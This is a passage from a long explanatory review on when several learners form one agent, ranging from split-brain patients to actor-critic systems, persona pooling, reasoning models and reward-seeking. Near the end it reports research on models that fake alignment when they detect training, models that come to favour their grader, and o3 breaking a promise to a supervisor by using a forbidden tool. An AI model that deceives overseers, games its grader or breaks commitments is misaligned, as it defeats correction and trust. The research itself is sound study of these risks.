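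The newest behavioural results favour the classic picture. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. When an experimenter touched one patient's finger, she indicated the correct place on the same hand in 26 of 26 trials, but the matching place on the other hand in only 4 of 30, which is no better than guessing. She could hardly arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision, but she then completed five of six patterns with her left hand. If the speaking hemisphere had no information about why the right hand had failed, her explanation was an invention, so the voice that Ismael compares to a court's may sometimes be uninformed.

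These were short bedside tests, with as few as one trial in some conditions, and one of the three patients did well with both hands on two tasks. The patients had also had surgery only 6 to 34 months before testing, so they had had less time to learn to cross-cue than the 2017 patients. A fourth patient, who still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed no sign of disconnection six years after surgery. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports brain scans consistent with this. A small remaining connection can apparently be enough to restore integration between the hemispheres, at least given time.

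de Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides, judge that the evidence cannot yet show whether such a patient has one conscious perspective or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely between four options and to indicate the choice only by imagining something, so that neither hand could give it away. A scanner would then read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree about a quarter of the time. Such a result would be strong evidence against a single decision-maker. Consistent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two decision-makers might have the same preferences or exchange signals through the deeper connections.

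The result might also fall in between. Some philosophers have suggested that a split-brain patient has a fractional number of perspectives, such as one and a half, or two perspectives that share some experiences and decisions but not others. This is partly a factual question about consciousness, which the working definition of an agent does not mention. But suppose that a patient's hemispheres made different choices in the scanner, and that her two hands still cooperated when she cooked dinner at home. Each hemisphere might qualify as an agent by the outcome test, but the patient cooking dinner would be one agent by Korsgaard's standard. A more detailed scan would not show which count was correct.

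## Formal tests of when several learners make one agent

Whether a hemisphere or the whole patient is the agent depends partly on what "agent" means. Some computer scientists have tried to define the word precisely enough to test whether something is an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that something is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

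### A causal test

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen side only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the same choice gets it with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

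Two further experiments help to identify the goal. In the first, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If moving the cheese still changes the choice, the mouse is not choosing for the sake of the cheese. In the second, the experimenter delivers the cheese wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese will then ignore changes in the ice, while a mouse that likes being on the right for its own sake will still respond to them.

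Outcome devaluation is a similar experiment, but it prevents the rat from learning anything new at the lever, while the causal test lets the system learn about the change first. A model-free controller, which never meets the working definition of an agent, therefore passes the causal test if we include its learning and fails if we freeze its values.

Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, a program that has finished reinforcement learning generally fails, while the training process passes.

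The test's result also depends on which variables the model includes, as one would expect if agency is frame-dependent. If the model leaves out the cheese, the test will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which a mouse is unlikely to do.

### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic system is a hard case for this test because neither of its learners has reward as its goal. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system that makes a single choice. The critic gives each action $a$ a score $Q(a)$, which is a prediction of the reward the action will bring. The actor chooses an action, the action leads to a state, and the state determines the reward $R$. The two learners maximise different quantities:

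$$\text{actor: } Q(a) \qquad\qquad \text{critic: } -(R - Q(a))^2$$

The actor does best by choosing the action with the highest score, and the critic does best by predicting accurately. If the critic predicts 0.7, its squared-error loss is 0.01 whether the reward is 0.6 or 0.8, so it gains nothing from the larger reward.

The causal test also identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is high scores and a critic whose goal is accurate predictions. If an experimenter holds the scores fixed and changes what the actions lead to, the actor chooses as before. The critic responds to changes in the reward, but only because they affect its accuracy.

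Yet the system as a whole plainly seeks reward. AI safety researchers use diagrams of such systems to work out what a program has an incentive to influence, so a misleading diagram could make a program look safer than it is. The researcher Paul Christiano had questioned the method because one apparently reasonable diagram showed only the critic as an agent, implying that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues noted that a coarser diagram, with a single reward-seeking agent, was also accurate, but did not explain why.

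### The pair as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains when several learners make one agent by using *causal abstraction*, a way to check whether a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. We make a change in the detailed model that the simple model can also describe, and summarise the result. We then make the corresponding change in the simple model. If the results match for every such change, the simple model is a valid abstraction. For example, a driver's model of a car may include only the fact that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster, and it can be a valid abstraction even though it leaves out the pistons.

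Suppose an actor can press a left or a right button. The left button opens a gate 30% of the time and the right one 80% of the time. The chance of a reward worth 1 is 0.9 if the gate is open and 0.2 if it is closed. An accurate critic gives the left button a score of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the right button 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the actor presses the right button. The simple model has no critic, only an agent that presses whichever button has the higher expected reward.

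| Change | Scores (left, right) | Actor presses | Single agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41, 0.76 | Right | Right |
| Swap the reward chances for an open and a closed gate | 0.69, 0.34 | Left | Left |
| Swap the effects of the buttons | 0.76, 0.41 | Left | Left |
| Fix the scores at 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | Left | The model cannot describe this change |

The two models agree for any probabilities, because an accurate critic's scores are the expected rewards and the actor picks the action with the higher score. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this, and conclude that we can validly describe the pair as one agent whose goal is reward.

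The abstraction covers only changes that leave the critic working properly. Fixing the critic's scores at 1 and 0 makes the actor press the left button, and its expected reward falls from 0.76 to 0.41. The actor and critic together then pursue whatever the critic scores highly. Stimulating an animal's dopamine neurons may be a change of this kind.

The equations also describe the pair only after learning has finished. Suppose the reward chances for an open and a closed gate swap, and the critic has to discover this with a learning rate of 0.5. If each press brought exactly the average reward, the right button's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.55, then 0.45, then 0.39. The actor would press the worse button three times before that score dropped below the left button's 0.41. The single-agent model's predictions for those presses are wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models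 do not naturally capture learning. This is a serious limitation for neuroscience, because researchers tell a rat's controllers apart by how the overtrained animal behaves just after its food has lost its value.

### Shared goals and fixed rules

A shared goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for two learners to form one agent. The actor and the critic form one agent without sharing a goal. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents share a goal but do not form one agent. Each chooses 0 or 1. Both receive a reward of 2 if they both choose 1, a reward of 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so it is not a valid summary of the pair.

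The result changes if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt. Both then choose 1, and we can treat them as a single agent. Whether two learners form one agent therefore depends on how they respond to each other as well as on their goals. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not make this distinction. When a robot helps a person and both have the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, which the researchers regard as a mistake.

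It would also be useful to know when a group cannot form an agent. Because any behaviour fits some goal, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy changes in response to some change elsewhere in the system. They then prove that a group's decision is not a non-trivial agent under two conditions:

- The simple model preserves all the information in the inputs to the decision.
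- Every part that contributes to the decision follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system.

The proof also assumes that the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed model, and that every change the simple model can describe corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one. Intuitively, if none of the parts ever changes its rule, their combined rule cannot change either.

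The condition about information matters because a model that omits details of the input can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a device always goes at a green light and stops at a red one. If a model records only that a light is on, and not its color, the device will appear to go 90% of the time when 90% of the lights are green and 10% of the time when 10% are, so it will seem to have changed its policy.

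Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help rule out collusion between AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other. This theorem is only a first step, because it does not apply if any contributing part keeps adapting its rule. A brain's learning systems adapt, so the theorem gives no reason to think they can't form an agent.

### Countries as agents

Few real groups will fit a single-agent model exactly. To measure how closely a group fits, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. The citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world's total pollution. Each country uses a voting rule to decide how much to pollute.

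The researchers made citizens value pollution less, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as an agent with the same kind of utility function as a citizen. A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated changes how to translate the citizens' preferences into a preference for the country, and the researchers tested it on 500 more. As a baseline, they simply predicted the pollution level from before the change. The errors below are averages, added up over the five countries:

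| Voting rule | Error of single-agent model | Error of baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to report honestly. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens, much as an arbitrator might add up the values of several modules. The single-agent model is exactly right here because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's own function. The error of 0.062 must therefore come from the network's imperfect learning. Under the third rule, each country follows the preferences of one citizen chosen at random.

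Jørgensen and colleagues take the small errors for the first two rules as a sign that the single-agent model works well for them. However, the errors may mostly measure how predictable each country is. In the fitted model, a country pollutes at the level

$$q = \frac{\alpha}{2} - \delta Q_W$$

where $Q_W$ is the world total, δ is a number estimated beforehand, and α reflects how much the country values its own pollution. The network can choose α afresh for every change. Whatever a country does, setting α to $2(q + \delta Q_W)$ makes the equation fit. Suppose a country perversely polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less pollution. The network could learn this pattern and represent it as a growing taste for pollution, and the country would look just as much like an agent.

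Predictions can also fail when a country acts like an agent. Under a random dictator, the country acts each time on the preferences of one citizen, whose utility function has exactly the assumed form. On any single occasion, the country is about as much like an agent as a country could be, but the predictions fail because the network has no information about which citizen will be chosen. A stricter test would hold a country's α fixed, change only the other countries, and check whether the country responded as its utility function implies.

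### Subagents as probability distributions

A group can act like one agent and still serve some of its members badly. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member would gain from joining. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. The whole combines them by *logarithmic pooling*:

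$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that subagent $i$ assigns to outcome $o$, the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, and $Z$ makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1. A subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. It gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher when the pool determines the outcome than when its own distribution does.

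For two outcomes, let $x_i$ be the probability that subagent $i$ gives to the first outcome, and $x$ the pooled probability. The subagent's gain is then

$$(x - x_i)\,\ln\frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}$$

Suppose one subagent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4. Their odds are 9 and 2/3, so with equal weights the pooled odds are √(9 × 2/3) = 2.45, which is a probability of 0.71. The first subagent loses 0.42 and the second loses 0.13. Different weights can put the pooled probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, but both subagents still end up worse off, because the first gains only above 0.9 and the second only below 0.4.

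If the second subagent's probability is 0.6 instead, both subagents favour the first outcome. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.79, and the second subagent gains 0.08 while the first loses 0.25. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two subagents with different probabilities can never both gain, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs.

A third outcome gives them something to trade. In this example, both subagents favour the same outcome but differ about the other two:

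| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Second subagent | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.79 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Because each subagent nearly rules out the other's second choice, multiplying their probabilities makes both second choices unlikely and moves most of that probability to the shared favourite. Each subagent's expected welfare rises by 0.026, from −0.554 to −0.528. With the plain average, each would lose 0.285. Averaging amounts to choosing at random which subagent determines the outcome, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never benefit every member. Logarithmic pooling can't either if each subagent is almost certain of a different outcome, whatever weights are chosen.

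### Whether probability can stand for preference

These results assume that the probability a subagent gives to an outcome measures how much it wants that outcome. This isn't generally true of people, since a student may be 90% sure of failing an exam and badly want to pass. Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they aim to bring about. Their example is a hungry agent that gives a higher probability to outcomes in which it gets food.

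The equation makes more sense for choices than for predictions. In the simulations of rats described earlier, the probability of an action was proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so its logarithm rose linearly with the action's value. If two modules choose this way, taking a weighted average of their values and applying the same rule gives exactly the logarithmic pool.

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers train neural networks, including language models, almost entirely by rewarding a high log-probability for the training data. But this training changes the network's predictions to fit fixed data, whereas in their theory the subagent's probabilities stay fixed and its welfare rises when the outcomes change to fit them. A weather forecaster who earns points for accuracy has a reason to improve the forecasts, but may not want the weather to become more predictable, let alone prefer rain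 after forecasting it.

Under this measure of welfare, a subagent that gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 would do better still if that outcome were certain, so it would not choose its own distribution. In the example with three outcomes, each subagent gains 0.026 by joining the pool, but would gain 0.318 if its favourite outcome always happened. Part of the apparent benefit of cooperation therefore comes from acting less randomly.

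Successfully dividing a system into subagents also doesn't show that those subagents exist. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any distribution that gives every outcome some probability into as many different subagents as we like. For example, if two subagents give one of two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their equally weighted logarithmic pool is 0.71. Subagents with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 produce the same pool. The first pair disagree about which outcome is better and the second pair agree, but the whole system behaves the same way, so we would need evidence from inside it to decide between the two divisions.

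### Opposed personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. After developers train a language model to be helpful, it can become easier to make it act in the opposite way, for example by asking it to play a role. Lee and colleagues represent the model as a pool of personas. If training gives more weight to a benevolent persona, "Luigi", while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, they conclude that an opposed persona, "Waluigi", must also gain weight to cancel Luigi's added influence.

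A simple case shows what this conclusion requires. Suppose a model gives either a friendly or a hostile reply. The log-odds of a reply are the natural logarithm of its odds, and the pool's log-odds are the weighted average of the personas' log-odds. The last three columns show different ways to raise Luigi's weight by 0.1:

| Persona | Log-odds of a friendly reply | Original weight | Waluigi gains | Mild helper loses | Only neutral loses |
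|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mild helper | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Waluigi | −4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a friendly reply | | 80% | 80% | 80% | 86% |

The general form of the theorem allows the model's behaviour to stay the same either because Waluigi's weight rises or because the mild helper's weight falls. To conclude that Waluigi must gain weight, Lee and colleagues also assume that it is the only opposed persona and that no other persona loses weight. These assumptions cannot hold if Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, because the weights must add up to 1. The conclusion is still true if a neutral persona can lose weight, as it does in the table.

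The assumption that behaviour stays almost the same is also questionable. Lee and colleagues defend it by noting that developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so that it keeps its abilities. But developers who train a model to be friendlier want friendly replies to become more common. Waluigi need not gain any weight if they allow the increase from 80% to 86%. If the penalty prevents an increase that large, training might raise Luigi's weight by less.

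This algebra doesn't require reading probabilities as preferences. It would work equally well for a pool of weather forecasts, so it gives no reason to think that something inside the model is resisting its training. We could also describe the original model as an equal pool of two friendly personas, with log-odds of 1.0 and 1.8, and no Waluigi. Lee and colleagues say that the personas' names are only heuristic and that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable in a trained model.

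They also prove that developers can reduce harmful behaviour more by bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by reinforcing Luigi alone. In their model, training can change behaviour only in directions that the existing personas provide, and a new persona may add a direction. For small changes, the largest possible reduction in the probability of harm is the size of the permitted change times a measure of how well the available directions match the harmful behaviour. Suppose the permitted change is 0.1 and this measure is 0.12. If the new persona contributes an independent 0.16, the measure becomes √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20, so the largest reduction rises from 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points.

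The advantage disappears if the existing personas already provide the new direction. The comparison also leaves out the effects of bringing out Waluigi. Training a model to show hostile behaviour may make it more hostile, and the later suppression would then have to undo that too.

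## AI systems that contain several learners

The personas in that algebra need not correspond to anything inside a trained model, but some AI systems do contain several learners. Designers build in some of these learners, and others emerge unplanned during training. Some language models also write out their reasoning as a debate among several people, although each voice probably doesn't have its own learner.

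### Learners built in by designers

When programmers build several learners into a system, they know what each one learns from. Examples include actor-critic systems and modular agents with separate learners for food and water. In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, Jang and Kim (2025) built a system modeled on a theory of arbitration in the brain. Its five neural networks each learn action values with a different version of Q-learning. The program gives more weight to the networks with the smallest recent errors, adds up the weighted values and takes the action with the highest total.

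The researchers tested the program on 26 Atari video games, changing the goal or the chance of a random move every 200,000 steps. In *Frostbite*, for example, the player normally scores by building an igloo and entering it, but in some periods the goal was to keep jumping between ice floes for as long as possible. The program beat three alternatives in 15 of the 26 games. However, a version that chose among the five networks at random did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from having varied learners, or from how the program distributed experience among them, rather than from the arbitrator. The same could be true of a brain, so the success of an animal with several learners is not evidence that it has a good arbitrator.

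Because all five networks learn from the same game score, their outputs differ only over how to raise it. The program specifies this shared score, so researchers don't need experiments to discover it.

### A learner trained by another learner

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described how one learning process could produce another. They used a *recurrent* neural network, which can carry information forward because its activity at each step feeds into the next. At each step, the network received an observation, its last action and its last reward, then produced an action and an estimate of future reward. Prediction errors, which stood in for dopamine, slowly adjusted the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another.

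The network trained on many short problems of the same kind. In one set, it chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards with unknown probabilities, and these probabilities changed from one problem to the next. A fixed preference for either option would not have helped, so to get more reward, the network had to use its activity to track which option had been rewarding.

The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and settled on the better one. Since the weights could no longer change, this learning must have taken place in the network's activity. This is *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which a slow learning process that changes the weights produces a fast one that doesn't.

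The researchers reproduced several findings from animals and people in the same way:

- In a 1949 experiment by Harry Harlow, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After six trials, they got a new pair. With enough practice on different pairs, they needed only one trial to find out which object to choose. The trained network did the same with pictures.
- People give more weight to recent results when the chances of reward change often. So did the network, as if it had raised its learning rate, although its weights were frozen.
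- In the two-step task, the network tended to switch after a win that followed a rare transition, as a planner would, even though a model-free method had trained it.

The last result doesn't show that the network searched through the consequences of its actions. The network's activity is a record of recent events, and a model-free learner with such a record can also look like a planner.

In the classic account, dopamine trains stored values in the striatum, and the prefrontal cortex contributes a separate system for planning. Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine also trains the connections of a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, and that the activity of this network is a learning system in its own right. The dopamine system would then have produced the prefrontal one. This could explain why reward prediction errors in the two-step task reflected model-based values. In their simulations,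 this happened because the network that estimated future reward had learned the structure of the task.

The simulations show only that dopamine could work this way, but an experiment in mice provides more direct support. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori and colleagues blocked a mechanism that changes connections in one prefrontal area. Mice that were still learning how to approach a task with changing rewards no longer improved from session to session, but expert mice could still learn from trial to trial within a session. This would be expected if slow changes in connections build the fast learner, which then works through neural activity.

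### In-context learning and knowledge in the weights

Language models can also learn with their weights fixed. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task that a model was never trained to do, the model can often do it. This is *in-context learning*. A model can instead rely on what training has stored in its weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines how these two strategies develop in a small *transformer*, the kind of network that most language models use.

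In each exercise, the network received two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character to label, which was always another example of one of the first two. There were 12,800 kinds of character, and each kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching example or use the label it had learned in earlier exercises.

To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the labels. Suppose character X had always been labelled 24 and character Y 25. In the test, X appears with 25 and Y with 24, and the network then has to label another X. It answers 25 if it is learning from the context and 24 if it is using its weights.

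In-context learning appeared early and dominated for a time, but it later disappeared and a hybrid strategy replaced it. In the hybrid, the network recalled the character's label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million exercises.

The strategies competed for the first of the network's two layers but shared the second, which hardly changed as one strategy replaced the other. To test whether this sharing mattered, the researchers trained a new network on exercises that only in-context learning could solve. It learned very slowly from scratch, but quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the earlier network. In-context learning thus developed more easily when the network could also learn the strategy that would eventually displace it. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, however, in-context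 learning never appeared.

Singh and colleagues summarise the competition in a toy model, which in simplified form is

$$\text{loss} = (E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha C$$

Training reduces the loss, in which the two $E$ terms are the errors of the two strategies and $C$ is a penalty for maintaining both in the first layer. If μ is 0.1 and in-context learning is perfect while the hybrid has an error of 1, the loss is 0.1. A perfect hybrid brings the loss to 0, so training eventually favours the hybrid even though in-context learning develops faster. If μ is 0, either strategy can bring the loss to 0, so training settles on in-context learning because it develops first.

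This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. Matching is easier if the character to be labelled is identical to one of the examples, rather than a different drawing of the same character, and the hybrid should then lose its advantage. With such exercises, in-context learning lasted, and it also showed no sign of declining in a larger, 12-layer network.

Whether this small network contained one learner or two depends on the same criteria as in the brain. The two strategies carry out different computations but share half their machinery, and they have the same goal, which is to produce the correct label. There is no sign of an arbitrator, because training itself shifts the balance between them.

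### Learned optimizers

A learner that arises inside a network might also acquire a goal that its designers did not choose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly by some standard represented inside it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

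1. Training keeps whatever changes to a network improve its performance.
2. In varied environments, a network that searches for good actions may perform better than one that stores a response to each situation.
3. A network that searches must have some standard by which it compares the options.
4. Training tests only what the network does, so it can't distinguish the intended standard from another that leads to the same actions during training.

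The network may therefore pursue a different goal once its circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things and use contraception. In the most worrying case, a network would detect that it was in training and behave as its developers wanted so that they would not change its goal.

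Later work supports the last step of the argument. In one example, developers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right, and when the coin was elsewhere, it often ran past it. But such a program need not be an optimizer, since "run right" could be a stored response that involves no search. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem more systematically, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that what the trained programs pursue depends partly on how salient different features of the environment are.

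Separate evidence suggests that networks can learn to search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) examined a network trained by model-free methods to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers found that the network represented where it would later push the boxes, and that altering these representations changed its moves accordingly. Neither line of work demonstrates what Hubinger and colleagues feared, a learned planner that uses its planning to pursue an unintended goal.

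### Debates in a model's reasoning

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out a long train of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, usually rewarding correct answers. Their reasoning often contains questions, objections and changes of mind, such as "Wait, that can't be right". Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that this resembles a debate and that it improves the answers.

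Researchers collected the reasoning that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and ordinary chat models produced on 8,262 problems. Another language model then looked for four features of conversation in it: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than the reasoning of a chat model with the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

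The judging model also divided the reasoning among speakers and described their personalities. In one chemistry problem, it found five speakers, including a sceptic who kept re-examining assumptions. To check its accuracy, the researchers gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words correctly with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that it can separate speakers in a text that has several, but it is weaker evidence that a text by a single author has more than one.

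In a smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the researchers then identified a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model must make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

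Conversation itself may not cause the improvement. The stronger pattern also led the model to check its results against the target more often, and part of the improvement was associated with this checking. An expression of surprise may help mainly because a check tends to follow it. Other randomly chosen patterns associated with conversation improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than patterns unrelated to conversation.

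In a training experiment, a model with 3 billion weights earned reward only for correct answers and the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicting perspectives became more common in its output. Before reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues also trained some models on examples of dialogue and others on examples of one person reasoning alone. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained on dialogue had reached about 38% accuracy and the others 28%. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, a model that had seen no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue.

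Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with their study, is less cautious. It refers to "the society of thought debating inside every reasoning model", although Kim and colleagues studied only two such models. Theephrase also treats voices in a text as parts of the system that wrote it.

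The voices do not appear to be separate learners. They all come from the same weights, which training adjusts according to whether the final answer is right, and no voice has its own reward. The voices also have no private information, because each voice's text becomes input for all the text that follows, unlike the hemispheres of a split-brain patient, which can each receive information that the other lacks.

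They are also poor candidates for agents. Unlike the food module in a simulated animal, they seem to have no goals of their own, since it is hard to see how the sceptic in the chemistry problem could fail while the model succeeded. The sceptic's objection does change what the model writes next, but a chess player can also change her next move by asking herself "What if he takes the knight?", and she is still one player.

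This could turn out to be wrong if researchers find that each voice depends on distinct mechanisms and that changing what one voice can achieve alters only that voice's contributions. So far, Kim and colleagues have found that strengthening the surprise pattern activates a wider range of patterns related to personality and expertise, but a single network that writes in varied styles should also show varied patterns.

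Reinforcement learning may not need to create new debaters. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a model before and after this training on mathematics. The two versions preferred different next words or word fragments at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choices at those positions and the original model's everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the improvement in accuracy. In one problem, the original model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checked for it. A few decisions like this could make a single learner's reasoning look much more like an argument.

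### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can change a model's goals as well as its reasoning. Developers usually score a model's work with an automatic *grader*, such as a program that tests the model's code. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

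In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both styles work equally well, so if each copy adopts the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

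The two authorities must have opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference, and models often inferred that others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users instead of the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, though on three of four sets of tasks it suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader.

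They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more strongly over the users, the leadership and an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less when two of those other authorities conflicted. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

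In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that the leadership wanted the opposite. When the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was to make it much more honest when the documents said that honesty would earn reward.

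This is close to the outcome test for animals, but Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what an action would earn instead of changing the action's results. The late version of o3 passes as a whole system, since its choices depend on the result it expects. The test doesn't show why it seeks that result. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from being trained away. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds finer distinctions, such as between seeking reward for a whole training episode and seeking it for a single action.

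Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training may explain the difference, but one failed replication on a different model can't establish that.

### Why some tendencies spread

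Training can strengthen a tendency that nobody rewards if it happens to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A bar means an average over all answers. The trait spreads if answers with the trait tend to have a higher $w$.

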